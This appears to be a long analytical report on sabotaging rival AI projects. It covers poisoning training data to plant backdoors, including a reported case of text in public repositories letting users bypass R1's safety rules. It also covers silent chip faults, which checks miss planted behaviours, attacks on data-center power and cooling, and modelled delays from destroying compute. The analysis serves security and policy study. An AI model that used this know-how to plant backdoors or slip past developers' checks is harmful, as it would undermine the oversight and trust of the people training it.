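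Poisoned public text is also hard to aim at one rival. The attacker can exclude the poisoned documents from its own training data, but any other developer that collects them may train on them. Post-training data is a more precise target because developers get most of it from private sources. An attacker would usually need an insider to reach that data, and the insider could also learn how the filters work.

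At least one attempt to tamper with a model outside the laboratory has reportedly succeeded. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories that later entered the training data of DeepSeek's R1 model, and users could then bypass the model's safety rules. This was subversion on a small scale, and R1 presumably remained as capable as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious about tampering in general, saying that nobody has shown it to be feasible in practice.

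### Chips that compute wrongly

Chips sometimes give wrong answers without reporting an error, usually because of manufacturing defects or wear. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Google expected it to affect the training of its first Gemini models every week or two (*Gemini*, 2023). Meta blamed it for six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or one every nine days. These accidents are the best available evidence of how hidden computing errors affect a model.

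*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 faulty machines that a cloud provider had removed from service with healthy ones. The researchers paired each faulty machine with a healthy one and trained the same model on both, fixing the order of every calculation so that any difference had to come from the fault. The largest error on any faulty machine was 5.1 percent of the size of the true correction to the weights in that training step.

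During pre-training, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next word, was almost identical on the faulty and healthy machines. The weights drifted steadily apart, but different weights can make an equally good model. When the team used the faulty machines to train an existing model further on question answering, most of the resulting models were about as accurate as those from healthy machines. The answers differed no more than if the team had shuffled the training examples differently.

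One faulty machine ruined the model trained on it. The model's loss jumped near the end of training, and it then got every question wrong on a test where the model trained on the healthy machine scored 91 percent. Models trained on two other machines had similar jumps earlier in the same task but recovered.

In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) deliberately caused errors at much higher rates than occur naturally while training small models on a single chip. Many of the errors did little harm, but others caused sudden jumps in the loss, invalid numbers or lasting changes to the weights. The team could limit the harm by detecting suspicious updates and repeating the latest training step. The protection in *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) kept the training of two small models close to normal despite injected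 errors, and added only 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time.

Small accidental errors therefore seem unlikely to degrade a model unnoticed, because training tolerates most of them and the rest tend to be conspicuous. But an attacker would choose the errors, and errors that always push a model in the same direction could add up. None of the three experiments tested errors of this kind, so their results are better evidence about accidents than about what a skilled saboteur could achieve.

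An attacker could try to build faults into the chips themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues mention tampering by insiders at chip factories. Faulty chips might go to many customers besides the intended victim, any of whom could discover the problem. Cloud providers also test new machines by running a small training job and comparing the output with known correct results. Such tests can miss faults that appear only later. Some of the machines Ma and colleagues studied had passed when new, and one computed correctly for 450 training steps before its errors began. A deliberate fault could also stay inactive at first, as Fast16 did until full-scale simulations were run.

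### How developers would notice

The loss curve is the simplest check. Sudden damage, such as random changes to the weights, makes the loss jump. The curve misses planted behaviors and slow drift, as the faulty machines showed. It also reveals little if the tampering began on the first day, since the developer has no clean part of the curve for comparison.

Evaluations measure what a model can do, so they are better at detecting a general loss of ability than a backdoor, which they rarely reveal unless the testers happen to use its trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think that examining a model's internals can often reveal backdoors that behavioral tests miss, but that doing so thoroughly is expensive for a frontier model. Developers also can't tell from a poor score whether the problem is sabotage or a bad design.

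Repeating a calculation on another machine is the most reliable way to find a faulty chip. Ma and colleagues tried a mathematical check that needs less computation, but found it unreliable. They suggest adding a spare group of chips that repeats one working group's calculations at each step. In a cluster with 100 groups, this would add 1 percent to the number of chips and check each group about once every 100 steps. A fault that appears only occasionally could go undetected for much longer.

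A developer can repeat a calculation exactly only if healthy chips give the same result every time. Training often varies from run to run, and Hendrycks and colleagues describe this variation as one of the things that could hide sabotage. Google had already made Gemini's training system fully deterministic, and engineers used it to replay calculations and isolate bad hardware. Developers can therefore make sabotage somewhat harder to hide, though Banerjee and Aarne think deterministic training still needs more research.

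Repetition does not help against bad code or poisoned data, because both machines will make the same mistake, as they did with Fast16.

Comparing sites has a similar limitation. When several sites train one model in step, a mistake at one site enters the weights at all of them. Altenbernd and colleagues point out that comparing the copies won't reveal it. Comparing two separate runs, with different staff and independently written code, would be more informative, but few developers would want to pay for a second frontier run. They could run the comparison on a small model, but it could only reveal tampering that also affects small runs.

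Data provenance means keeping records of where training data came from and who changed it. With a digital fingerprint of each file, a developer can tell whether someone altered the data after collecting it, but not whether the data was already poisoned when it was collected. Reading the data doesn't always reveal poisoning either. Banerjee and Aarne describe an experiment in which an AI judge failed to filter out poisoned examples even though it had exact details of how the attack worked.

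A fingerprint of the finished weights can reveal whether someone has replaced them with a doctored copy. Fingerprints are much less useful during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no fixed version to compare them with. Saving every intermediate version would help investigators afterward but would take an enormous amount of storage.

An attacker would have to evade all these checks at once, and they miss different problems. But most of them work best at catching faults in individual machines. An attacker who can change the code every machine runs and knows which results the developer watches has a much better chance of going unnoticed.

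### Hidden faults and open attacks

A hidden fault would have to do a lot of damage to delay a rival by the weeks or months that Dean considers possible. If a fault wastes a fraction *f* of a project's progress for a time *T*, the project falls behind by *f* × *T*. A fault that wastes 10 percent for 90 days causes a delay of nine days. To cause a month's delay in the same period, it would have to waste a third of all progress, and the developer would almost certainly notice.

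Sabotage is therefore more likely to delay a developer by months when its engineers can see the damage but can't find the cause, as the ByteDance colleagues describe. The engineers then lose time searching for the cause, in addition to the time lost to the fault itself.

The attacker may never learn whether its sabotage is working. It can't see the rival's loss curves without a spy, and a disappointing model might have turned out that way without the sabotage. A government that has planted a fault therefore can't safely count on having gained time. An open attack, such as shutting down a site, takes effect immediately and is easier for the attacker to confirm. But the disruption is usually brief, since the victim starts repairs at once, and the attack invites retaliation.

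Secrecy reduces the risk of retaliation but doesn't remove it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect some covert attacks to cause little diplomatic trouble because they leave few signs of intrusion. Banerjee and Aarne point out that a state caught attacking a foreign AI company could still face retaliation. It would also lose its access, and perhaps an agent or a rare software flaw it had been saving for another operation.

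Discovering a fault lets the developer end it, but the discovery can also cause the longest delay. A developer that finds a bug that wasted 10 percent of its progress can fix the code and keep the model, but if it finds signs of a backdoor, it may no longer trust the model at all. Going back to a checkpoint from before the tampering could set it back the whole 90 days, plus the time needed to work out when the tampering began. A backdoor that never affected the model's performance could therefore cause ten times the delay of the bug.

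The attacker can't count on that reaction, since the developer might keep using the model under closer supervision, especially in a race. Hidden faults also take time to benefit the attacker. A government with a year left might accept gaining nine days over three months, but one that expects its rival to reach AGI within weeks has much more reason to attack openly.

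## Can attacks on electricity and cooling stop an AI data center?

An attack on electricity or cooling can stop an AI data center, but probably not for long unless it destroys equipment. Operators who lose only power or cooling can usually restart within hours or days. If they lose a large transformer and have no spare, they could wait months for another.

### How electricity reaches the chips

Electricity usually reaches a large site on high-voltage lines. Transformers at a substation lower the voltage to a level the equipment can use. Batteries protect the chips from brief interruptions, and diesel generators start if the grid fails. Some newer sites also have their own gas turbines. Nearly all the electricity the chips use turns into heat, which pumps, chillers and fans have to remove.

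Each layer of backup lasts a different length of time. The figures below are typical of large data centers in general, and an individual AI site may differ.

| Backup | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Second grid line or transformer | Loss of the first | Indefinitely, if it can carry the full load |
| Batteries | The gap before generators start | A few minutes |
| Diesel generators | A grid failure | Often a day or two on stored fuel, longer with deliveries |
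| On-site gas plant | Some or all of the normal load | As long as gas keeps arriving |
| Stored cold water | The gap while chillers restart | Minutes |

Generators normally take over within about a minute, so a fully protected site might not lose any computation in a blackout. But training can resume from a checkpoint, so it could be cheaper for a developer to let the chips stop and keep only the storage and cooling running. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, describes full fault tolerance as duplicating the whole system, including the AI hardware, and few developers would buy a second frontier cluster to keep it idle.

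Training also puts unusual strain on this equipment, because all the chips in a cluster work and pause together. *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers* (Malik, 2026) cites a power executive who compares a gigawatt data center to Boston, with half the city's demand disappearing and returning within seconds. These swings are wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems far sooner than operators expected. A site's backup may therefore be weaker than designed, and engineers could mistake deliberate damage for ordinary wear.

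Data center fires and power failures have doubled since 2024 (DCD, *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*). Part of the increase is presumably because there are more data centers.

### Why AI racks overheat quickly

A rack is a cabinet of servers. A conventional rack uses roughly 5 to 10 kilowatts, while one with 72 of NVIDIA's recent AI chips uses about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1,400 kilograms. If cooling stopped and the heat spread evenly through the rack, the time it would take to warm by a given amount would be

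time = mass × heat capacity × temperature rise / power

With a heat capacity of about 0.5 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, the AI rack would warm by 10 degrees Celsius in 1,400 × 0.5 × 10 / 120, or about 58 seconds. A rack of the same weight using 8 kilowatts would take nearly 15 minutes. The chips would heat up faster because the heat starts there and takes time to spread.

Operators therefore have much less time to fix a cooling fault at an AI site than at an older data center. However, the chips slow down or switch off before they get hot enough to break, so a cooling failure normally stops a cluster without ruining it. The American Security Project warns that cooling failures can also destroy hardware. That seems most likely if the automatic shutdown also fails.

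Many cooling systems also need a steady supply of water. A medium-sized data center uses about 300,000 gallons a day for cooling, and the largest can use 5 million. Most of the water systems that serve big clusters of data centers are municipal utilities or rural cooperatives with few IT staff. In November 2023, Iranian hackers broke into equipment at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the authority had to switch to manual operation. A data center can reduce this risk by storing water or using a closed cooling system, which needs much less.

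### How long real failures last

Accidents give some idea of how long an interruption would last. In August 2023 a brief drop in grid voltage stopped some of the chillers at a Microsoft data center near Sydney. Staff could not restart them all in time, and customers had problems for nearly two days. In November 2025 a cooling failure at a data center near Chicago halted trading on the CME futures exchange for about ten hours.

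A battery fire in September 2025 did much more harm. It started in equipment meant to protect a data center in Daejeon from power failures. The fire damaged the data center and took hundreds of South Korean government services offline, many of them for weeks.

None of these incidents was an attack or involved a frontier training run, but they suggest that physical damage matters more than the initial loss of power or cooling. A run that stopped for ten hours would lose little more than those ten hours, so it would take about 70 such outages to delay it by a month. Sandworm's 2015 blackout in Ukraine lasted less than ten hours.

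The one-month delay in "Arms Race" would make more sense if the Americans had damaged equipment that China could replace from stock, or if Chinese engineers had kept the site closed while they looked for the intruders.

### Equipment that takes years to replace

Manufacturers usually build large transformers to order, and waits have grown. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a mid-2025 survey by the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, in which large power transformers took an average of 128 weeks, or about two and a half years, to arrive. The largest units, which connect power plants to the grid, took 144 weeks.

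The Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn reports in *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高* that the wait for a transformer is now more than two years, up from 12 to 16 weeks before the pandemic, and that some special orders take as long as four years. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, also puts the current wait at more than two years, but says it was already about six months in 2022.

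Generators are scarce too. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines roughly two years before it signed a deal to sell their electricity to Microsoft. The smaller diesel generators that data centers use for backup have often taken more than a year to arrive.

The transformer shortage could worsen before it eases. Only one American company makes the special steel used in transformer cores, and several new North American transformer factories will not open until about 2028. *Grid-Supporting Equipment Supply Chains Constrain the Feasible Pace of Power System Expansion* (2026), a Johns Hopkins University study by Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao, projects that if electricity demand grows quickly, the United States will be 14.5 percent short of the transformers it needs in 2030. If a trade disruption also cut supplies of materials from less predictable trading partners by 70 percent, the shortfall would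 be about 25 percent.

The share of this equipment that comes from China is harder to establish. The United States imports about 80 percent of its large power transformers, but Wallstreetcn names Mexico and South Korea as the main suppliers. China matters more as a source of parts. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) claims that the overwhelming majority of American transformer substations contain Chinese-made components, but gives no percentage. American technology companies also buy Chinese circuit boards, optical networking parts and liquid-cooling equipment.

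Someone could tamper with Chinese parts before delivery, or China could stop delivering them. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), recommends moving production of the most important parts out of China for both reasons. Harris and Harris expect that in a close race China would quietly send scarce parts to its own data centers first. China could probably also repair its own sites faster, since it has a large electrical equipment industry. That would make American attacks on the power supply of a Chinese site like DeepCent's less effective than Chinese attacks on an American site.

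Repairs could take much less time than the two-year waiting list for transformers suggests. An operator might have a spare, take one from a site still under construction, or keep part of the cluster running on the transformers that still work. It could also pay for earlier delivery. Dvorkin expects manufacturers to deliver first to whoever pays the highest premium, which would favor a rich AI company over a small utility. A government that considered the site vital could order suppliers to serve it first. With these options, the delay might be a few months, or weeks if a suitable spare were nearby.

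Destroying such equipment by hacking alone is also harder than switching it off. American government researchers wrecked a diesel generator with remote commands in a 2007 test. But Sandworm's attempt to do lasting damage in Ukraine in 2016 failed, and there appears to be no public case of hackers destroying a large power transformer.

### The $20,000 attack

The most alarming estimate comes from Harris and Harris, who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the American government. They claim that an attack costing $20,000 to $30,000 could disable a $2 billion data center for more than six months. They withhold the method and target from their public report, but the attack is physical, so their estimate is little evidence of what hackers could do.

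The estimate is based on a visit Harris and Harris made to one data center in November 2024 with former special forces and intelligence personnel. One of the special forces operators thought a strike that destroyed a key component would cost less than $20,000 if the attacker already had the necessary parts. They then asked the site's head of security how long it would take to get the site running again. "A year? Six months at least," he replied.

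These are informed guesses by people who know such sites or attacks, but Harris and Harris don't provide a repair schedule or a test to support them. The security chief may not have known what spare parts the company could get elsewhere. The cost estimate also seems to cover only the attack itself. A foreign government would also have to pay for planning, getting people and equipment into place, and getting them out again.

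Outside confirmation is limited. Perrigo's TIME article, *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, reports that an attack had already targeted one component of a similar data center and would have shut the facility down for months if it had succeeded. But that information also came from Harris and Harris. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an independent expert who spoke to TIME, agreed that American AI companies are poorly matched against Chinese intelligence, but he was discussing stolen technology, not downtime.

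The long waits for transformers make six months believable if the attack destroyed something similar and the data center had no spare. The low cost is believable too, because expensive equipment can be fragile. But one of the special forces operators said that simple, cheap additions to the site could block the cheapest versions of the attack. If data centers have installed these since the report came out in April 2025, its figures may be out of date.

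The figures also may not apply to the largest sites. A gigawatt site costs tens of billions of dollars and needs many transformers, so losing one transformer would probably shut down only part of the site. Harris and Harris identify a weakness worth fixing, but they do not show that anyone with $30,000 could stop a frontier AI project.

### Chinese hackers in American utilities

Chinese hackers have already spent years inside the networks of American utilities. In February 2024 American agencies reported that the best-known group, Volt Typhoon, which works for the Chinese state, had kept access to some communications, energy, transportation and water networks for at least five years.

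The FBI identified about 200 victims, including 13 gas pipeline operators, according to the American Security Project. The hackers spent ten months inside the network of the small utility that supplies electricity and water to Littleton, Massachusetts.

American officials think the hackers were preparing for sabotage. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, a joint warning from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, links the intrusions to a possible "major crisis or conflict with the United States". *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026) recounts that Microsoft concluded in 2023, with medium confidence, that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia. Both explanations suggest that China had a war in mind, probably over Taiwan, and neither mentions AI.

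Efforts to remove Volt Typhoon have had limited success. In December 2023, American authorities deleted the group's malware from hundreds of hijacked routers it used to hide the source of its attacks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. But the security company Dragos found that the group kept attacking American utilities through 2025. The Record's *Researchers warn Volt Typhoon still embedded in US utilities* adds that investigators may never find some of the breaches.

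By October 2026, researchers had traced another network that Volt Typhoon built after the US crackdown. *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the operation had lasted three years and, according to sources, had affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

A second Chinese state-backed group, QTFY, targeted American power companies. American authorities disrupted its operation in August 2026 (Jones, 2026, *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure*). Cybersecurity Dive describes the operation's purpose as espionage and other activity, so this case is weaker evidence of plans for sabotage.

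There appears to be no public case of either group cutting off anyone's electricity. Their access could still spare China the long preparation that Sandworm needed in Ukraine, if it includes the right utilities. But hackers inside a small town's utility don't control the high-voltage lines that feed an AI site, and they would also have to deal with the site's backup power.

### What a defender can do

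The American government has started to plan for attacks that succeed. Geller (2026) reports in *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* that in June 2026 the acting head of CISA called major disruptions inevitable, and that cybersecurity policy has shifted from prevention toward resilience. CI Fortify, a government program, is partly a response to Volt Typhoon (The Washington Times, 2026).

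Generating power on site protects a data center from a grid failure. Harris and Harris think a developer could build 3 to 5 gigawatts of gas power at one site fairly quickly if the government waived environmental rules, and cite xAI's gas turbines in Memphis as an example. But turbines are in short supply, and a site that runs on gas needs a working pipeline. Volt Typhoon's 13 pipeline victims show that Chinese hackers could still reach the site's gas supply.

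Operators can also air-gap the computers that control power and cooling, though an insider or a part tampered with before delivery could still let an attacker in. Staff who can run the equipment by hand can limit the damage, as they did in Ukraine. IAPS advises building in such protections from the start because adding them to a finished data center costs more and is sometimes impossible.

Spare transformers are probably the best defense against a delay of many months. A large transformer costs millions of dollars, far less than the chips that would otherwise sit idle. The Johns Hopkins researchers recommend more standardized designs, so that one transformer can replace another. They also recommend sensors that show how much load each transformer can safely carry, which could help an operator get more out of the ones that survive an attack. The main difficulty is getting spares, since every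 transformer in storage is one fewer for a new data center. Spares also have to be stored far enough away that the same attack doesn't destroy them.

A developer with several sites can move its most important work by loading a recent checkpoint at another site and taking chips from something less urgent. If it has five equal sites and loses one, its total computing power falls by 20 percent, but its main training run might lose only a few days. Smaller experiments or customers would get less computing power, because there is little to spare. DeepCent would find this much harder, because by late 2027 its zone holds about 70 percent of China's AI compute.

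### Effects on the public grid

An attack on the grid around an AI site could also cut power to homes and hospitals. CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* points out that the American grid is so interconnected that an attack in one region can affect others. The public could also be without power for longer than the intended target, since an AI company can outbid a local utility for a replacement transformer.

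Even an attack that affects only the data center can disturb the grid. When a large site suddenly stops drawing power, the grid has too much electricity until power plants reduce their output. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost at once, removing around 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid. Operators avoided a blackout, but larger AI sites could cause larger imbalances. Data centers have since disconnected unexpectedly from both the Eastern and Texas grids, and the American Security Project reports that grid operators changed how they model and monitor data centers as a result.

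These side effects make an attack on electricity more likely to escalate than one on training code. The victim might not believe that the attacker only wanted to slow an AI project, especially if it already suspected the same hackers of preparing for war. A blackout would also put public pressure on the government to retaliate.

An AI site with its own gas plant and no connection to the public grid would be safer from a regional blackout. But a rival government might be more willing to attack it, because shutting it down wouldn't affect anyone else's electricity.

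## How much delay would destroying a rival's computers buy?

Destroying most of a country's AI chips would probably delay its AI development by between a few months and a few years. The delay depends mostly on whether the country keeps getting new chips, which would let it make up its losses quickly.

Physical destruction gives a rough upper bound on the damage hackers could do to the same hardware. Hackers can switch a cluster off and might break some of its equipment, but they seem unlikely to wreck nine-tenths of a country's chips. The bound applies only to hardware. Unlike a missile strike, hacking can also give engineers reason to distrust a model or its code.

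### Why the losses wash out

Suppose a country's stock of AI chips doubles every nine months, and an attack destroys 90 percent of the stock without touching the factories. New chips keep arriving on the original schedule, so the country has everything it would have had anyway, minus the chips it lost. After *t* months, its stock as a multiple of the pre-attack stock is

2^(t/9) − 0.9

The stock is back to its old size when 2^(t/9) reaches 1.9, which takes

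9 × log₂(1.9) ≈ 8.3 months

Destroying even more chips would gain the attacker little extra delay. A country that lost half its chips would need about five months to replace them, and one that lost all of them would need nine, because in nine months it would receive as many chips as it had before the attack.

The country needs much longer, about 30 months (9 × log₂(10)), if it has to grow again from its surviving chips. This would happen if the attacker also cut the supply of new chips by 90 percent and kept it there.

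| Months after the attack | Stock if production continues | Behind schedule | Stock if supply also falls 90% | Behind schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 30 months | 10% | 30 months |
| 8.3 | 100% | 8 months | 19% | 30 months |
| 12 | 162% | 6 months | 25% | 30 months |
| 24 | 545% | 2 months | 63% | 30 months |
| 36 | 1,510% | Under 1 month | 160% | 30 months |

If its production is intact, the country is only two months behind schedule after two years, because the destroyed chips would have been a small part of its stock by then. An attack therefore hurts most if the rival needs its chips right away. These times are proportional to the time the stock takes to double, so a country whose stock doubled every 18 months would take twice as long to recover.

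The table counts chips, not research progress. After an attack, researchers keep what they have learned and can continue working on the surviving chips, but they can run fewer experiments until replacements arrive. Estimating how long AI development would be delayed requires a model of how research depends on chips.

### The compute-denial model

A quantitative model published in 2026 estimates how long losing chips would delay the United States or China in reaching a target, such as the amount of computation needed to train a superintelligent AI. The target is measured in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more chips. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, each existing chip provides twice as much effective compute.

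The model's other main inputs come from existing forecasts and data. Global chip growth comes from Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, and each country's share and cluster sizes come mostly from the research group Epoch AI. China starts with about 14 percent of the world's AI compute, and its share falls to 9 percent by the time of the attack because the model assumes tighter limits on imports, smuggling and remote access. The AI Futures Project's model of software progress then calculates how much AI methods improve with the available chips. An attack reduces the number of chips, and the delay is the difference between the dates at which the country reaches the target with and without the attack.

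| Strikes | What the attacker destroys | Effect on the rival's schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal, on data centers | 50 to 90 percent of existing compute, once | Very little delay |
| Minimal, on the supply chain | The leading chip and packaging factories | Up to nearly ten times as much delay, but only if the attack comes early |
| Medium | Both of the above | Not much more delay at best, but the attack stays useful for longer |
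| Maximal | Both, and then 90 percent of new compute every month | By far the longest delay |

Striking data centers alone has little effect because the industry is growing fast and most of the chips that will matter don't exist yet. Striking factories does much more because it cuts off those future chips. Only a handful of factories make or package the most advanced chips, and losing them could remove over 90 percent of future supply for years. But by the time a rival is close to superintelligence, it has already installed most of the chips it needs, so the attacker has to strike data centers.

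Maximal strikes work better because the losses multiply. If the factories produce a tenth of the planned chips and the attacker destroys nine-tenths of those, only about 1 percent of the planned total survives. The attacker has to keep this up indefinitely, which in practice means a long war.

The model's author summarizes the results as a delay of roughly one to five years. That range is for extensive attacks, and the weakest ones achieve much less. No simulated attack in the last year before superintelligence gained more than three years. Governments are most likely to consider such an extreme attack when superintelligence looks close, but by then the best opportunity has passed.

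Even these delays would take a very large operation. One conservative estimate is several dozen targets, and a single target may include several computing halls or factory buildings. Such an attack would be especially difficult for China because it would have more sites to hit, its military has less reach, and destroying the factories that supply American companies would also cut off the foreign chips that Chinese developers use.

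### Pooling the survivors

The victim can recover much of the loss without new chips by taking existing ones from other users. The model assumes that after an attack the government gives the leading AI company nine-tenths of the country's surviving chips and of all later ones, and that the company uses them only for AI development. This reallocation nearly cancels the delay from a medium strike.

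Suppose the leading company has a quarter of the country's AI compute. In the model, serving customers takes 37 percent of that share before the attack, which leaves about 16 percent of the national stock for research and training. An attack then destroys 90 percent of all the chips in the country. If the company's research gets nine-tenths of what remains, it has 9 percent of the original stock, so it loses a little over 40 percent of its compute instead of 90 percent.

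With the same starting shares, an attack that destroyed less than about 82 percent of the country's chips would leave the company with more compute for research than it had before. The author similarly argues that a Chinese blockade of Taiwan could frighten Washington into pooling its chips, speeding up the American project the blockade was meant to slow.

Pooling chips has drawbacks that the model leaves out. Chips in scattered buildings are less useful for a single training run than the same number in one cluster, and other companies and their customers would suddenly lose their AI services. A government can also pool its chips only once. In AI 2027, China has already pooled most of its chips in DeepCent's zone, so it would have few others to draw on after a strike there.

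### How far to trust the estimates

The model assumes that the victim keeps building data centers as planned, which may be too generous because investors and insurers don't like paying for buildings that a foreign military might destroy. The model's author accepts this but suggests that a government might pay instead if it considered the chips vital. There is some evidence of investors' and insurers' reluctance in the Persian Gulf, where the cost of insuring data centers has risen since Iran attacked several in March 2026. Plans for Stargate UAE, an AI campus originally meant to cover ten square miles, are reportedly under review, although Iran has only threatened it. Connor Martin describes both developments in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

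If investors were frightened off or a war damaged some factories, recovery would take longer than eight months but not necessarily as long as 30. If new chips arrived at half the planned rate, a country that had lost 90 percent of its stock would need about 13 months to replace what it lost. Chips also need working transformers and cooling, which could take longer to replace than the chips.

The assumptions about software are harder to check. The model's chip forecast and theory of software progress come from people connected with AI 2027, so it isn't an independent test of that scenario. In both, AI speeds up its own improvement so strongly that a crippled project soon gets more out of its remaining chips. The three-year limit depends on this. If better methods come mainly from large experiments, a project without chips would be held back for longer, and strikes would be worth more than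 the model estimates.

Strikes might also achieve less. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that some advances in AI don't depend on big clusters in known places, so attacks on such clusters seem unlikely to stop them. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), similarly questions whether sabotage can deny a rival progress.

The model has a more basic limitation for the question of hacking, which is that it leaves out cyberattacks. Its author says nobody knows how efficiently they would work. But they would usually cause less delay than destroying the computers, since an outage delays a project by little more than the time its chips are off.

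Hackers have one advantage over missiles because a flaw in widely used software could let them into dozens of sites at once. But to cause the delays in the model, they would then have to ruin the hardware at most of those sites, which is far beyond any publicly known cyberattack.

### The data center strikes of 2026

Until 2026 there was little experience of what happens when a military attacks modern data centers. Iran and Ukraine have since provided some.

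On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026). AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from the fire suppression systems.

Cloud companies divide each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centers that can take over from one another. flyingpenguin's *Datacenters Are America’s National Security Blunder Vulnerable to Small Drones*, a post on a security blog, points out that the Iranian strikes took down two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. The usual backups failed because their designers had planned for independent breakdowns, and an enemy can hit several sites on the same day.

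In September, about six months after the strikes, AWS concluded that it could not restore data and other resources that customers had kept only at two of the damaged facilities. Most customers had resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy.

Ukraine's campaign in October was larger. In four days its drones hit three of the six Russian data centers owned by Yandex, the country's main search and cloud company. The Sasovo site caught fire on the night of October 7 and shut down, the Kaluga site lost some of its equipment on October 9, and the Vladimir site shut down after an attack that weekend (Antoniuk, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, 2026). Kyiv called the strikes a response to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers (Meduza, *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers*, 2026). Later strikes hit a Sber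 data center and a VKontakte server farm (Euronews, *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities*, 2026).

After Ukrainian drones damaged Yandex data centers, people in several countries could not order taxis, and some Russians could not access their money. Early forecasts were for a slow recovery. An industry source thought replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026), and experts cited by Euronews spoke of months or years.

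Yandex's services came back much sooner. The company had restored the key functions of all of them by October 29, three weeks after the first strike, according to the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti (*«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов*, 2026). By early December, users could again reach 99.99 percent of the files on its storage service (Vedomosti, *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы*, 2026).

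The forecasts may still be right about the buildings, because a cloud company can run its services from surviving sites long before it repairs the damaged ones. *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost* (Tom's Hardware) reported that Yandex had opened secret availability zones after the strikes.

Yandex could not restore 2.84 percent of its cloud customers' data because the strikes had wrecked the equipment and the affected customers had no backups on the platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Yandex has since made backups the default.

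### What the strikes leave open about training

Experience in both countries shows fairly clearly that commercial cloud work resumes within weeks if it can move to another site, even if the original site is still down. Data with no copy elsewhere may be lost permanently.

A training run is harder to move than a cloud company's work, because few companies have a second large cluster standing idle. All three of Yandex's supercomputers for training AI were in the data centers that Ukraine hit, so its undamaged sites had no equivalent machine. But a training run is easier to back up. The developer needs a recent checkpoint and copies of its code and data, whereas a cloud company has to protect the files of many customers, some of whom never asked for a backup. A careful developer would therefore keep nearly all its progress but lose the computers it needs to continue training.

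It is unclear how long the strikes will disrupt Yandex's AI work. On October 12, Meduza described the fate of the supercomputers as uncertain. A month later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* that they were damaged. There appears to be no public record of how many chips the strikes destroyed or what happened to any training run. Those facts would help most in testing the compute-denial model.

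Russia would be an unusual test case. The supercomputers use Nvidia's A100, an American chip several generations old that Russia can't easily replace, so Russia's recovery may be closer to the 30-month case than the eight-month one. Martin expects the strikes to set back Russian AI but have almost no effect on the global race, because Russia was already as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

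Distant sites are also harder to attack. Iran and Ukraine both attacked sites within reach of their own drones. Clancy and Naugle take the Gulf strikes to show that cheap long-range drones can threaten very expensive data centers, which is true for a site a few hundred kilometers from the attacker. To hit a site in the American interior or western China, the attacker would need much more capable weapons, or agents who could launch small drones from nearby.

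### Concentrating or dispersing chips

A government that expects attacks has to decide whether to put its AI chips in a few places or many. In AI 2027, China chooses one enormous zone. This makes some kinds of protection easier, since there is one perimeter to guard, fewer staff to vet, and fewer outside connections to cut. But data centers are large, hard to hide, and impossible to move, so an enemy knows where to attack.

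Spreading chips across more sites makes a country less likely to lose nearly all of them, but it doesn't necessarily reduce the expected loss. Suppose an enemy can attack every site and has a 50 percent chance of destroying each one. The expected loss is half the chips, however many sites there are. But a country with one site has a 50 percent chance of losing everything, while a country with ten equal sites has only about a 1 percent chance of losing nine or more. The enemy also has to mount ten attacks instead of one.

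Spreading the chips across more sites protects the project from missiles but makes its weights easier to steal, because a thief needs to get into only one site that holds them. If each site has a 5 percent chance of a successful theft, ten sites that all hold the weights give the thief a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Both calculations treat the sites as independent, which they may not be. Ten sites may share a flaw if they run the same software, or lose power together if they are on the same regional grid. Two Emirati zones failed on the same day, which shows how misleading a count of sites can be if it ignores what could hit several at once.

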